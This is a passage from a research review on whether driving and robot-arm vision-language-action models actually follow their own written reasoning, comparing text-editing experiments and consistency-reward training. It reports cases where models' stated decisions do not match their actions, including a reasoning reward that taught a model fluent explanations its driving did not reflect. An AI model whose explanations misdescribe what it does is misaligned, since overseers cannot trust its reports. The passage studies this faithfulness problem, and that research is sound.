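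Relying heavily on recent speed is dangerous when something blocks the road. In CARLA scenes with a stationary obstacle 8 to 30 metres ahead, 58.1% of Alpamayo 1.5's predicted paths ran into it. This happened even though the model's text often identified the obstacle and a simple classifier could detect it almost perfectly from the model's internal representation of the images.

The action expert can brake. Cercola and colleagues used the obstacle's exact position to push the path towards a stop while the expert was generating it, without changing the model's weights. The share of paths that hit the obstacle fell to 14.5%. All the remaining failures were at 8 metres, where it was no longer possible to stop for some obstacles.

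This seems to contradict the CARLA runs in which Alpamayo 1.5 always stopped for a car in its lane. The starting conditions may explain the difference. In their standard scenario, Nguyen and colleagues placed the stopped car 60 metres ahead, so the model could brake gradually and its ego history would show it slowing. In many of the scenes where it failed, the model's own car was still moving at speed close to the obstacle. But in another simulator, with a stationary car inserted 40 metres ahead and repeated replanning, the front-collision rate rose from about one run in four to about four in five.

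Cercola and colleagues also changed the text indirectly, by placing a stopped car 8 metres ahead and turning it from facing along the lane to standing across it. The share of texts that demanded a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the distance the model planned to travel changed by only 0.41 metres, and it increased rather than decreased.

This is weak evidence of a failure to act on the text. Cercola and colleagues acknowledge that turning the car also changes the images, so the test doesn't isolate the text. Most of the predicted paths at 8 metres already involved braking almost to a stop, so the text could change little. Also, because a car is longer than it is wide, turning it sideways about its centre moves its nearest point more than a metre further away, so a slightly longer path could be correct.

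Another model, Senna, shows the same gap between what it describes and what it decides. It outputs its driving decision in words and often mentioned a stopped vehicle ahead, but it chose to slow down or stop in 12% of cases whether or not the vehicle was there.

Chembu and colleagues took one real scene, in which a car accelerates straight ahead through a green light, and inserted five conflicting texts. The texts described an approaching pedestrian, called for an emergency stop at a red light, or told the car to accelerate hard, turn left, or turn right. They repeated the test with the images masked, the ego history masked, and both masked.

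Alpamayo 1.5 produced nearly the same path with all five texts in every version of the test. OpenREAD, another driving model, also ignored the texts when it had images. When its images were masked, its paths varied with the text, and they varied more when the ego history was also removed. OpenREAD apparently can follow text but relies on it only when better information is missing.

The result for Alpamayo 1.5 is hard to reconcile with the other experiments. Without images or ego history, the text is the only remaining information about the scene, so even a weak influence should be visible. One explanation is that the inserted text never properly reached the action expert. Re-inserting the model's own text would not have ruled this out, since the path should stay the same whether or not the text got through. A text already known to change Alpamayo's path would have been a better check. Chembu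 and colleagues also judged the paths by eye from plots, where a 0.4-metre change would be easy to miss.

A larger part of their work somewhat supports the view that Alpamayo's path responds poorly to language. They asked models to predict a path under an imagined change, such as a traffic light turning red, and collected 1,000 reference paths for comparison. Alpamayo 1.5's path moved appropriately in 16.8% of cases and stayed essentially the same in 34%. But because the question gave only the change, the model had to work out the consequences, which is harder than following a decision already written in its reasoning.

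### Whether the car does what its own text says

All these edits show how a model responds to text that somebody else supplies, but a passenger reads the model's own text and wants to know whether it matches what the car will do.

Manalu and colleagues selected scenes in which the text described a move to the left or right, and checked whether the path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path did so in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes (93%). The figures were 71 of 155 scenes (46%) for Alpamayo 1.5 and 59 of 121 (49%) for R1, so by this measure Alpamayo's stated direction predicted the side no better than chance.

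The endpoint is a fair measure for turns at a junction. AutoVLA's typical endpoints after "left" and "right" were 7 metres apart, which suggests that many of its statements were about turns. The endpoint is a poor measure for small movements on a bending road. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) gives an example in which Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge left around a rubbish bin. The path ended 6.58 metres to the right of where the car had been pointing, so the endpoint test would count it as a contradiction. But the lane curved to the right, and measured from the lane's centre, the car moved from 0.96 metres on the right to 0.54 metres on the left, as Alpamayo had written it would.

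In a scene like this, the endpoint mostly measures the bend in the road. If Alpamayo's statements are largely about nudges, bends would push its agreement rate towards 50%, which is the rate for both versions.

Left and right bends should be about equally common in both groups of paths, so bends alone should still leave some difference between the groups. Yet Alpamayo 1.5's typical endpoints after "left" and "right" were only 1 centimetre apart. Some cars may have passed the obstacle and returned to the middle of the lane before the path ended. With 155 scenes and bends of several metres, chance could also hide a difference of a metre. The model may often fail to make the movement it announces, but the endpoint test can't establish this.

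Human judgement gives a more favourable result. Yu and colleagues collected 150 pairs of text and path from Alpamayo 1.5 in reconstructions of real drives, then set aside 50 whose text misdescribed the scene, proposed something dangerous or made no sense. People who could see the path from above and watch the video judged that the path carried out the stated manoeuvre in 74 of the remaining 100 pairs.

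The 74% and the 46% describe different kinds of statement. Of the 100 texts, 61 said to keep to the lane, which a car will usually do anyway, and only 16 announced a lane change. One person made most of the judgements, although a second person agreed on all ten cases they both judged.

Stated speed is also difficult to check. Nguyen and colleagues checked whether the text and the path agreed on accelerating, keeping speed or slowing down. ORION's text and path agreed in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scenario. Alpamayo 1.5's agreed in 96% of cases when a stopped car was more than 20 metres away, but in only 13% when it was between 10 and 20 metres away. The low figure partly reflects timing because, as they explain, the car it was driving had slowed to a crawl early, while the text still called for slowing down.

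ORION thus has better agreement than Alpamayo 1.5, and AutoVLA follows its stated direction more often, but both respond less to the meaning of their text. This is probably because the text and the path depend on the same inputs. For instance, if AutoVLA's navigation instruction is to turn left, the model can write "turn left" and turn left without the sentence causing the turn.

Changing the images rather than the text has the same limitation. Manalu and colleagues erased objects that the models had named as reasons for their decisions. The models' new texts no longer mentioned those objects, but their new paths didn't always match the texts. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's text changed from nudging right to nudging left while its path stayed about the same.

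*Lost in Fog* (Yu et al., 2026) added noise, fog and other disturbances to R1's camera images in 1,996 scenes. The path deviated 5.3 times as much when the text changed as when it did not, so a changed text could be a useful warning sign. The result doesn't show that the text changed the path, because a disturbance strong enough to change one would probably change the other too.

### Why the verdicts on Alpamayo 1.5 differ

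| Researchers | Scenes | Change | Comparison | Result | Verdict on the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Simulated, mostly empty roads | Orders to stop or accelerate | The model's own text | 0.35 to 0.39 m shorter over 2 s after orders to stop | Strongly causal |
| Manalu and colleagues | Real | A different decision | Blanked cameras | 14% to 19% as large an effect | Weakly coupled to behaviour |
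| Cercola and colleagues | Real, and simulated with a stopped car | Swapped text, and a car turned sideways | Removed ego history and blanked cameras | Smallest effect of any input on speed | Little influence on speed |
| Chembu and colleagues | One real scene | Five conflicting texts | The usual path | No visible effect | Decorative |

Much of the disagreement comes from what the effect is compared with. Nguyen and colleagues asked whether it differed from zero, and it clearly did. The others asked how large it was relative to another effect. If a changed decision has 19.5% of the effect of blanking the cameras, and removing the ego history has ten times the effect of blanking the cameras, then the changed decision has about 2% of the effect of removing the ego history. This estimate is rough because the two groups measured distance differently, but it shows how the same result can look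 substantial or negligible depending on the comparison.

The ego history may help explain the large effect in simulated driving. In a single prediction, it reduces the effect of a sudden order to stop, because it shows a car moving at normal speed. But when the order is repeated, the car slows a little, the ego history then shows a slower car, and the next prediction is slower still. Text with little influence on each prediction could therefore have a large effect after several seconds.

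Simulated images probably made Alpamayo 1.5 rely more on its text than it would when driving on a real road. Nguyen and colleagues accept this and describe their effects as upper limits, though they expect the direction to hold. But the type of image can't fully explain the results, because the test with the sideways car also used CARLA and found almost no effect. The content of the scene seems to matter more. On an empty road, the model sees little that conflicts with an order to stop, whereas a car 8 metres ahead is already a reason to brake, whatever the text says.

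The tests also measure different types of movement. The "strongly causal" verdict comes only from speeding up and slowing down, and the 71 out of 155 result only from left and right movement. Both could be correct if Alpamayo 1.5 follows its text when changing speed but not when steering. The text edits tested on real images don't settle this, because they changed both kinds of decision and the effect was reported as a single distance.

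Part of the difference may come from the replacement texts. Manalu and colleagues made sure that every swapped sentence contained a different decision, but Cercola and colleagues don't report doing so. On ordinary roads, the decision in many texts is to keep the lane or follow the vehicle ahead, so some of Cercola and colleagues' swaps may have replaced a decision with the same one.

Finally, tests with inserted text overstate how much the words matter in normal driving, because researchers write that text to conflict with the scene. Alpamayo 1.5's own text usually describes an action that the images and the car's past motion already suggest. That would explain why deleting the text changed the path no more than paraphrasing it did, although a contradictory decision moved the path by half a metre. The text seems to have a noticeable effect mainly when it describes an action the model would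 not otherwise have taken, including when the text is wrong.

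## Editing the text of robot-arm models to see whether the arm follows

The effect of a text edit is easier to score on a robot arm than on a car, because the arm either completes its task or doesn't. Tests on arms suggest that the text can determine a model's goal, such as which object to handle, but that text about the gripper has little effect on what the arm does.

Zawalski and colleagues ran an early test of this kind with ECoT in 2024. They chose some of its hardest tasks, such as putting a mushroom in a tall cup or picking up an unfamiliar object. A person could interrupt each attempt once with a remark such as "the cup is tall" or "release the mushroom now!". ChatGPT rewrote ECoT's reasoning to fit the remark, and the researchers kept the rewritten text in place for five steps. ECoT's success rate on these tasks rose from 32% to 80%.

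The person could influence the arm only through ECoT's text. OpenVLA and RT-2-X, which don't write text, received similar corrections through their instructions and improved less, so the interruption alone probably doesn't explain ECoT's improvement. But ECoT's text includes the next movement, such as "move left", so correcting it can come close to steering the arm by hand. The researchers inserted only helpful corrections, so the test doesn't show whether ECoT would follow bad ones as readily.

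DeepThinkVLA's text is less specific about movement. It gives the locations of the relevant objects and the next sub-goal, such as moving the butter into the basket, and the model then produces ten steps of movement at once. Two groups edited this text in 2026, and their results seem to conflict.

### Correct text under a wrong instruction

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026) edited both the instruction and the model's text. They used LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tasks that all take place in the same scene, with a stove, a cabinet, a wine bottle, a bowl and a few other objects. Because the scene is the same for every task, only the language specifies whether the model should, for example, turn on the stove or put the bowl on the plate.

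The table shows the four conditions for the task "turn on the stove", with the average for all ten tasks in the last column. An attempt counts as successful only if the arm completes the original task, regardless of the edited text.

| Instruction | Text before the movement | Success, stove task | Success, all ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the stove | The model's own | 100% | 97.3% |
| Names the stove | Names another object instead of the stove | 60% | 76.5% |
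| Names another object | The model's own, based on the wrong instruction | 3% | 11.5% |
| Names another object | Names the stove | 90% | 59.3% |

For the last condition, the researchers ran the model on the correct instruction, kept its text and discarded its movements. They then gave the model that text with the wrong instruction and had it produce new movements.

In this condition, the text is the only input that names the stove. Success on the stove task rose from 3% to 90%, and the average for all ten tasks rose by 47.8 percentage points. If the text had no effect and each task were equally likely to improve or get worse, the probability that all ten would improve, as they did, would be 1 in 1,024. This is strong evidence that the text can cause the arm to pursue a particular goal.

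The effect varied a lot between tasks. Putting the wine bottle on the rack improved only from 0% to 10%. The 95% confidence interval for the average improvement runs from 32 to 64 percentage points, mostly because there were only ten tasks.

Even with the correct text, success stayed 38.0 points below the normal rate. Before running this condition, Trinh and colleagues had recorded a prediction that the gap would be 5 to 15 points, because they expected the text to determine the goal almost entirely. Evidently, either the wrong instruction still influenced the movement or the conflict between the two texts disrupted the model.

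The 47.8-point gain also combines two effects, because the researchers replaced a wrong text with a correct one. Removing the wrong text might alone account for some of the gain. Trinh and colleagues did not test the wrong instruction with no text, which would have separated the two effects. Removal seems unlikely to explain much of the gain, since with no text the model would have no instruction to turn on the stove.

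Inserting the text could also have disturbed the model. The procedure duplicated the markers around the text, and the researchers checked its effect on only one action. When they re-inserted the model's own text, no component of that action changed by more than 0.024, while the largest component of the arm's movement was 0.092. The check on the Alpamayo models was more reassuring because they produced exactly the same path. Any disturbance here would affect the size of the result more than its direction, because the duplicated markers contain no information about stoves.

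### Wrong text under a correct instruction

When the instruction was correct but the text named the wrong objects, success fell by 20.8 points. The model still had the correct goal in its instruction, and it achieved that goal in most attempts.

Trinh and colleagues looked at recordings of five attempts at the stove task. In three, the edited text named a basket, a moka pot or milk, none of which was in the scene, and the arm still turned the stove on. In the other two, the text named the cream cheese, which was on the table, and the arm moved toward it. One of these texts said the knob was on the cream cheese and that the arm should turn it. The arm never touched the stove's knob and ran out of time.

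The arm may follow the wrong text mainly when the text names something it can reach. Five attempts are too few to establish this, but the overall result for this task is consistent with it. The researchers chose each replacement at random from a list of object names. By a rough count, 10 of the 28 possible replacements for "stove" (36%) name something in the scene, and the arm failed in 40% of its attempts. If the pattern holds, a plausible mistake would affect the arm more than the average drop of 20.8 points suggests.

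In earlier tests, the same kind of edit cost 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal but much less on the three other LIBERO sets:

- **Spatial (6.2 points).** The arm always puts a black bowl on a plate. The instruction says which of two identical bowls to take.
- **Long (4.7 points).** The tasks have several steps, but eight of the nine scenes appear in only one task.
- **Object (3.2 points).** The arm always puts something in a basket, and each of the ten scenes has its own task.

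A model trained on these tasks can often identify the task from the scene, so it relies less on language. It can't do this in LIBERO-Goal, where the text has its largest effect.

In the earlier tests, the researchers also reversed directions such as "left" and "right", reordered the sentences and replaced half the words with random ones. Each of these edits changed average success across the four sets by less than 4 points, compared with 8.3 points for swapping object names. The researchers inserted all these texts in a similar way, so the small effects suggest that the insertion itself does little harm.

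One result doesn't fit neatly with the idea that object names are what matters. When a large language model rewrote the text into plausible but wrong plans, with instructions to name wrong target objects, success fell by only half a point. Trinh and colleagues think the rewriter kept many of the original object references to keep the plans plausible. If so, these plans were a weaker test of wrong objects than they appear to be.

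### Correcting the text, reversing it or removing it

In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) edited DeepThinkVLA's text because their system for correcting the text had not made the arm more successful. They used the altered scenes of LIBERO-Plus because the model succeeds almost every time on the standard tasks. The model received the correct instruction throughout.

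They ran the same 100 attempts with eight versions of the text. In four versions they changed only one type of claim, for example turning "is now holding" into "is now not holding". The last column shows how often the gripper command differed from that in the original run.

| Text | Success | Different gripper command |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 86% | |
| Corrected | 89% | 19.1% |
| Grasp state reversed | 87% | 26.7% |
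| Object identity changed | 87% | 25.8% |
| Spatial claims changed | 88% | 24.2% |
| Action reversed | 91% | 18.8% |
| Gibberish | 90% | 22.2% |
| None | 91% | 18.6% |

The success rate was lowest with the model's own text, but the 95% interval for every difference includes zero. For the version without text, the interval runs from no change to a 10-point improvement. So the experiment can't show that the text hurts performance, and it probably couldn't detect a small benefit from correcting the text.

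A hundred attempts are still enough to reject the idea that the arm simply follows its text. The edit that reversed the action changed "grasp" to "release". An arm that followed the edited text would keep opening its gripper when it needed to pick something up and would fail nearly every time, but the arm succeeded in 91% of attempts.

Gripper commands differed from those in the original run in 19% to 27% of the edited blocks of ten steps, but removing the text or replacing it with gibberish changed them about as often as reversing its meaning. Some of these differences may only be in timing. If the arm reaches the object slightly earlier than it did originally, its gripper also closes earlier, so the commands differ for a while even though the arm is doing the same thing.

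The edits did not send the arm towards or away from its target either. The average distance the gripper moved towards the target object changed by at most 1.3 millimetres, and every interval again included zero.

### Does the gripper do what the text says?

Karnik and colleagues also checked the model's unedited text against the movement of the robot's fingers. They searched for words about grasping or releasing, which appeared in 81% of the texts, and measured whether the gap between the fingers changed by more than 2 millimetres during the next ten steps. The fingers moved in the stated direction in 9.0% of cases, moved in the opposite direction in 14.9%, and did not move detectably in 76.1%.

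Even a perfectly truthful model couldn't score near 100% on this test, so the 9.0% is less bad than it looks. Picking something up and putting it down requires the fingers to close only once and open only once. Suppose a task takes 120 steps and the model writes one text every ten steps, for a total of 12, ten of which mention grasping or releasing. If the fingers close during one ten-step block and open during another, a matching movement can follow at most two of those ten texts, or 20%.

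For most of the task, the fingers should not move. The model may write "pick up the cream cheese" several times while the arm is still moving toward it, and the fingers should stay open until the arm arrives. The text may also mention grasping when the arm is already holding the object, and then the fingers should stay closed.

The fingers moved after 23.9% of the texts that mentioned grasping or releasing, close to the 20% in the example. A fairer measure is therefore how often the direction matched the text when the fingers did move, which was 37.5%. If openings and closings were equally common and unrelated to the text, about half would match. So even allowing for the short time window, the model's text poorly predicts what its fingers will do next.

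Most of the mismatch involved release. When the text mentioned releasing or opening, the fingers closed in 23.7% of cases and opened in 8.7%. A likely reason is that the text describes a later step than the arm has reached. In one of Karnik and colleagues' examples, the model wrote that it was holding a moka pot and would now put it on the stove, while its gripper was empty. Closing the fingers around the pot would then be the right action, even though it contradicts the text.

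This would also explain the results when the correction system improved the text. Movements matching the text rose from 9.0% to 14.0% and opposite ones fell to 10.4%, but the total share of texts followed by any movement hardly changed, and success did not improve. The simplest explanation is that the corrected text more accurately described what the fingers were going to do anyway.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

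The most important difference is whether the model could get its goal from anything besides its text. Trinh and colleagues found their largest effect when the instruction was wrong and only the text named the right object. Karnik and colleagues never changed the instruction, so their model could always get its goal from the instruction, even when its text was gibberish.

*DeepThinkVLA* (Yin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) had reported a similar pattern. Replacing the text with blank placeholders barely changed average success on the four LIBERO sets, from 96.8% to 96.5%, but replacing it with random text lowered success to 85.1%. The paper suggests that the model uses the text when there is any and otherwise relies on what it learned to do from the images.

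Without text, the model can't rely on images alone in LIBERO-Goal, because they don't reveal the goal. It still succeeded on 96.0% of those tasks, so it must have taken the goal directly from the instruction. This fits Trinh and colleagues' finding that a wrong instruction still did harm when the text was correct.

The studies also edited different kinds of text. Trinh and colleagues changed which object the text named, which can change the goal. Three of the four edits by Karnik and colleagues instead changed claims about the grasp, the positions of objects or the next action. In their tests, a wrist camera often shows whether the gripper is holding something, so a sentence about the grasp is of little use to the model, particularly as a judge model found only 69% of its grasp claims to be correct.

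Karnik and colleagues' edit to object identity is the closest to Trinh and colleagues' test, and it had no measurable effect. The choice of tasks may partly explain this. If the 100 attempts were spread evenly over the four types of task, only about 25 came from the Goal type. A 19-point drop there would mean about five extra failures, and changes in the other 75 attempts could hide them.

The small sample doesn't fully account for the difference. Trinh and colleagues found an average drop of 8.3 points over all four sets, just outside Karnik and colleagues' 95% interval for changing the object, which runs from a 5-point drop to a 7-point rise. The altered scenes in LIBERO-Plus may matter, or the two groups may have chosen different kinds of replacement object. A better test than either study provides would be to repeat the object swap on many LIBERO-Goal tasks and record whether the arm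 goes for the substituted object.

The results for meaningless text are harder to reconcile. Yin and colleagues found that random text cut success on LIBERO-Goal from 96.8% to 60.2%. Trinh and colleagues replaced every word at random and found a 16.5-point drop on the same benchmark. But gibberish did no measurable harm in Karnik and colleagues' test, where the interval extends only to a 1-point drop. The type of nonsense may matter, since random text that happens to name an object could mislead the model more than meaningless characters would. The studies may also have tested different versions of the model. Yin and colleagues' figures match their scores for a version without reinforcement learning, while Karnik and colleagues tested one that had it.

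These results suggest that editing DeepThinkVLA's text will correct its actions best when the edit supplies a goal that the instruction doesn't make clear. Telling the model that it has not yet grasped the cup will probably have little effect.

### When text still helps the arm

Yin and colleagues also retrained DeepThinkVLA with the same procedure but no text, and it succeeded in 93.8% of attempts. The version trained on text succeeded in 97.0% with its text and 96.5% with the text blanked out. Training on text therefore accounts for most of the 3.2-point gain, as it did in Chen and colleagues' simulated tests.

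Having the text helped more when familiar movements stopped working. Yin and colleagues limited how the simulated arm's joints could move, so it had to reach the same goals in new ways. Success fell to 72.6% with text and 68.8% without. With 2,000 attempts in each condition, the 3.8-point difference is about two and a half times its standard error. Removing the text lowered success slightly more, by 4.3 points, in the version without reinforcement learning, so the extra training did not make the model more dependent on having text in this test.

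Yin and colleagues also describe an attempt in which the arm dropped the butter. The model wrote again that the butter needed to go into the basket, then picked it up and finished the task. A comparison model without text kept repeating a failed grasp. This is only one pair of examples, and the two models differ in more than their text, but restating the goal could plausibly help an arm recover from a mistake.

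### A model that fails without its plan

Another robot-arm model, CoTinyVLA, depends much more on its text. It has only 0.9 billion parameters. At the start of a task, it writes a plan, a list of sub-goals that it keeps until the end. Before every eight steps of movement, it adds a short note on the current phase, the state of the gripper and the next action. In *CoTinyVLA*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) replaced the plan with an empty or contradictory one, and success fell by 40 to 45 points, even though the instruction still named the goal.

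DeepThinkVLA performed almost as well without its text, possibly because it was trained differently from CoTinyVLA. Its developers started from π0-FAST, a robot model that already acted without writing. Duan and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why ECoT's actions changed little without its reasoning. CoTinyVLA started from a general vision-language model and learned its movements with a plan available, so it may never have learned to act without one.

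Lee and colleagues conclude that the plan guides the actions. The large drop shows that the model needs a suitable plan, but not that the arm would follow a wrong plan. If it did, a contradictory plan should do much more harm than an empty one, because it would send the arm to the wrong goal, while an empty plan wouldn't conflict with the correct instruction. But the two did similar harm. The driving models AutoVLA and ORION showed a similar pattern. To find out whether CoTinyVLA follows its plan, researchers would have to record which goal the arm pursues when the plan and the instruction name different ones.

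## Training models to do what they say

Imitation teaches a model to reproduce recorded text and movements, but it doesn't directly penalise the model when the two contradict each other. Several groups have added training that does. Agreement between words and actions rose considerably in their models, and the actions stayed about as good or improved slightly. It is less clear whether the words now cause the actions.

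### The three rewards for Alpamayo-R1

NVIDIA added reinforcement learning after the imitation stage. The model makes several attempts at the same scene, each with a text and a path, and each attempt gets a score. Training then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. According to *Alpamayo-R1*, the score combines three rewards.

A large reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1, assigns the reasoning reward. It compares the driving model's text with the sentence in the training data and gives 5 points if the decision and its causes fully match, and 0 if the two are unrelated or opposite. The path does not affect this reward.

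To calculate the consistency reward, software converts the path into a sequence of manoeuvres, such as "gentle decelerate" or "stop" for speed and "steer left" or "go straight" for steering. It then extracts the intended behaviour from the text and compares the two using fixed rules. The attempt gets 1 point if they match in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. For example, "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk" should match a path that slows, stops and stays straight, but not one that swerves left. An attempt also gets 0 if its text contains no recognisable decision, so the model can't earn the point with vague text.

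The path reward penalises distance from the human driver's path, collisions and jerky movement.

The consistency reward covers the decision but not the reason for it. If the model writes that it is stopping for a red light and then stops, it earns the reward even if a pedestrian was the real reason.

NVIDIA tested the rewards on a model with 0.5 billion parameters. The table gives results for the most likely of six attempts.

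| Training | ADE | Reasoning score (0 to 5) | Consistency (0 to 1) | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reasoning reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Reasoning and consistency rewards | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Both, plus a safety reward | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

With the reasoning reward alone, the text got much better, but the path error rose by 7 centimetres and consistency between the text and the path fell. NVIDIA concludes that the model had learned to write fluent explanations that its driving did not reflect. Some of the drop in consistency may have occurred simply because the text became more specific, which makes it easier to contradict. At one construction site, the original model wrote that it was following a red car at a steady speed, while the trained model wrote that it was nudging right to avoid the barriers.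 A path that continued straight would match the first text and contradict the second.

Adding the consistency reward raised consistency to 0.85 and lowered the path error to 1.92 metres, even though nothing in that run rewarded accurate paths. This is probably because the reasoning reward brought the text closer to the human driver's decision, while the consistency reward brought the path closer to the text. In one of NVIDIA's examples, the text called for slowing, stopping and then accelerating at a stop sign. The original model stopped halfway and didn't start again, but the trained model completed the sequence.

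NVIDIA did not test the consistency reward alone. Without the reasoning reward, the model might have learned to describe whatever actions are easiest to match, such as keeping its lane at a steady speed.

Agreement between the model's text and its path did not make the driving safer by itself, as the rate of close encounters fell clearly only with the safety reward. The final model's text and path still disagreed in about one case in six. NVIDIA gives no error ranges for any of these figures.

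The reinforcement learning also works on paths that the backbone writes as tokens, but the action expert produces the path on the road. Any agreement the backbone learns between what it says and the path it writes still has to carry over to the expert. NVIDIA has kept reinforcement learning in newer models such as Alpamayo 2 Super.

### Better paths without better reasoning

NVIDIA's averages don't show whether the path improved in the same scenes as the text. Foutter and colleagues examined this in 200 scenes by comparing Alpamayo models from before and after reinforcement learning. One annotator judged whether the two models' texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. Separately, the researchers recorded which model's path was closer to the human driver's.

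Steering improved most reliably where the annotator preferred the new text. But it also improved where both texts were equally good, where neither fitted the scene, and even where the annotator preferred the old text. When the two texts were of similar quality, speed improved about equally whether or not they fitted the scene.

Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasoning and performance inconclusive, which seems right given that they had one annotator and 200 scenes split into six groups. The result is also possible if a model does follow its text. For example, two models can both write "yield to the cyclist", and the one that brakes at a better moment will have the better path even if its reasoning is no better.

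### Five checks and what they prove

Foutter and colleagues trained their own driving model to write a description of the scene, a justification and a decision before its path. They then defined five checks:

- The description fits the camera image.
- The justification follows from the description.
- The decision follows from the justification.
- The path carries out the decision.
- The path also does what the justification describes.

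The last check catches paths that arguably carry out the decision but contradict the justification. For example, a path might speed up when the decision is "speed adaptation" and the justification describes slowing for a bend.

If each check gives 1 for consistent and 0 for inconsistent, the score for the whole trace is their product, so a single failure makes it 0. The proof that a faithful model always scores 1 uses the strict definition of faithfulness, in which the model produces each step only from the one before. Everything relevant in a step must then come from the previous step, so a perfect judge would find each neighbouring pair consistent. The justification and the path are not neighbours, but the justification can affect the path only through the decision, so that pair must also be consistent, and all five checks give 1.

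Failing any check rules out faithfulness in this sense, but passing all five doesn't establish it, because the model may still reach its action without using the text. Foutter and colleagues say consistency can filter out unfaithful text but can't certify how the model reached its action.

The proof also assumes that the model uses words in their ordinary sense. A model that always turned left after writing "turn right" would fail the check on its path, even though its words completely determined the turn. Imitation makes such a private code unlikely, but the causal definition alone doesn't rule it out.

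### Training with a critic

Because no perfect judge exists, Foutter and colleagues trained a critic called Pinocchio to estimate whether each pair is consistent. They trained it on 40,000 examples labelled by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of the examples contained deliberately inserted contradictions. In a trial with 100 traces, Gemini's labels matched the majority judgment of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check.

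They then trained the driving model with two rewards, Pinocchio's scores and path accuracy. The table compares this model with three others on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. All the training scenes came from the United States.

| Reward | ADE | Path carries out the decision | Passes all five checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.12 m | 60.1% | 27.7% |
| Path accuracy | 4.17 m | 73.6% | 43.4% |
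| A judge's comparison with expert reasoning | 4.28 m | 78.3% | 57.5% |
| Pinocchio and path accuracy | 4.32 m | 82.5% | 61.4% |

Foutter and colleagues report improvements of 4% and 18%, which are percentage points in the last column. However, the path error was about 4% higher than with the reward for path accuracy alone. On scenes from the United States, the lead over the judge-trained model shrank to 2.4 points.

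Pinocchio supplied the training signal, and Gemini, which had labelled Pinocchio's training data, also judged the results. The model was therefore trained indirectly on Gemini's judgments, and some of its lead may come from text that Gemini accepts but a person would not. This doubt applies most to its small lead over the judge-trained model, which described the scene more accurately (76.9% compared with 69.2%). The Pinocchio-trained model's advantage came from the two checks on the path.

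Foutter and colleagues also tested the models on rare events. They used Gemini to insert hazards such as a fire, a falling cyclist or an oncoming vehicle into 66 real scenes, then counted the scenes in which the text and path both responded to the hazard and the text accounted for the response. The Pinocchio-trained model managed this in five scenes (7.6%) and Alpamayo 1.5 in three (4.6%). The claim of 1.6 times the responsiveness comes from this difference of two scenes, which could easily be chance.

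The separate scores show that the Pinocchio-trained model's path responded to the hazard in 21 scenes, but in 16 of them the text either missed the hazard or didn't properly explain the response. Even after training for consistency, most of the car's reactions to unfamiliar hazards had no matching explanation.

### Agreement without influence

A model can earn a reward for agreement between its text and its path in two ways. The path can start to depend on the text, or both can follow more reliably from the same images. Model B, from the invented example at the start, braked equally often whatever it had written. If training made it write "slow down" and brake every time it saw a pedestrian, its agreement would rise from 79% to 100%, but swapping the sentence would still not change how it drove. ORION is a real model of this kind. Its path usually agrees with its text but does not depend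 on the text's meaning.

Foutter and colleagues' results suggest that much of the rise in agreement can come from more accurate paths. Rewarding only path accuracy raised the share of paths that carried out the stated decision from 60.1% to 73.6%, probably because the text already named the right decision in many scenes and the more accurate paths matched it. With Pinocchio the share rose to 82.5%, so more than half of that gain was possible without rewarding agreement.

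The researchers also tried a reward based on swapping in other reasoning during training, which comes closer to rewarding the reasoning's influence on the path. The resulting model passed all five checks in 43.9% of cases, almost the same as with a reward for path accuracy alone. A consistency score can't show whether the model's path had come to depend more on its text. To test that, researchers would need to edit the trained models' text.

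Rewarding agreement between a model's text and its actions can make the text influence the actions when a scene allows more than one decision. Suppose a car could pass an obstacle on either side, and the model writes "nudge left" in half its attempts and "nudge right" in the other half. If the car's path doesn't depend on the text, the two will match only about half the time, so the model has to use the text to match it every time. But the reasoning reward pushes every attempt towards the one decision in the training data, so it may remove the variety the model needs to learn to use its text.

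Inserted text affected Alpamayo 1.5's path more than Alpamayo R1's. This is some evidence that training can make a model's text influence its actions, although reinforcement learning was not the only difference between the two models.

Alpamayo 1.5's path did not clearly match its own text more often than R1's did. Nguyen and colleagues compared stated and actual changes of speed in 20 combinations of scenario and distance. Alpamayo 1.5 agreed with its text more often than R1 in 11 of them and less often in seven. In Manalu and colleagues' test of left and right, both models' agreement was close to chance. If anything, this is the opposite of what we would expect if the objection were right, because influence increased while agreement stayed about the same. However, the speed comparison used simulated images unlike either model's training data, and the left-right test relied on the path's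 endpoint, which is a poor measure of small movements.

At low speed, Alpamayo 1.5's path showed very little agreement with its text. At 2 to 4 metres per second, the path kept the speed constant in 2,124 of 2,125 measurements, whether the text called for accelerating or slowing down. Chembu and colleagues conclude that current driving models produce text in parallel with the path rather than as a step towards it. They base this partly on a test in which removing the text barely changed the path, but that result could also occur if the text was redundant.

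### Making the words necessary

Renz and colleagues designed SimLingo's training around this problem. If developers write an instruction afterwards to describe what an expert driver did, the model can usually infer the action from the image without the instruction. They therefore paired the same image with several instructions, each with a different path. They call this "action dreaming" because the car never drives these paths.

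To create the examples, software takes a moment from a simulated drive and calculates where the car would go if it sped up, braked, aimed for a certain speed, changed lanes or drove towards an object. The other road users repeat their recorded movements. Some of the paths end in a crash, so the prompt includes a switch that sets whether the model should follow every instruction or reject unsafe ones.

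In a simulated town not used in this training, SimLingo produced a suitable path for 81% of instructions, compared with 25% for a version trained only on the simulator's standard navigation commands. These averages match the five categories in the results table, but the paper's text gives 73% and 28%. The clearest improvement was in lane changes, where success rose from 3% to 83%. SimLingo's success rate was lowest for driving towards objects, at 58%.

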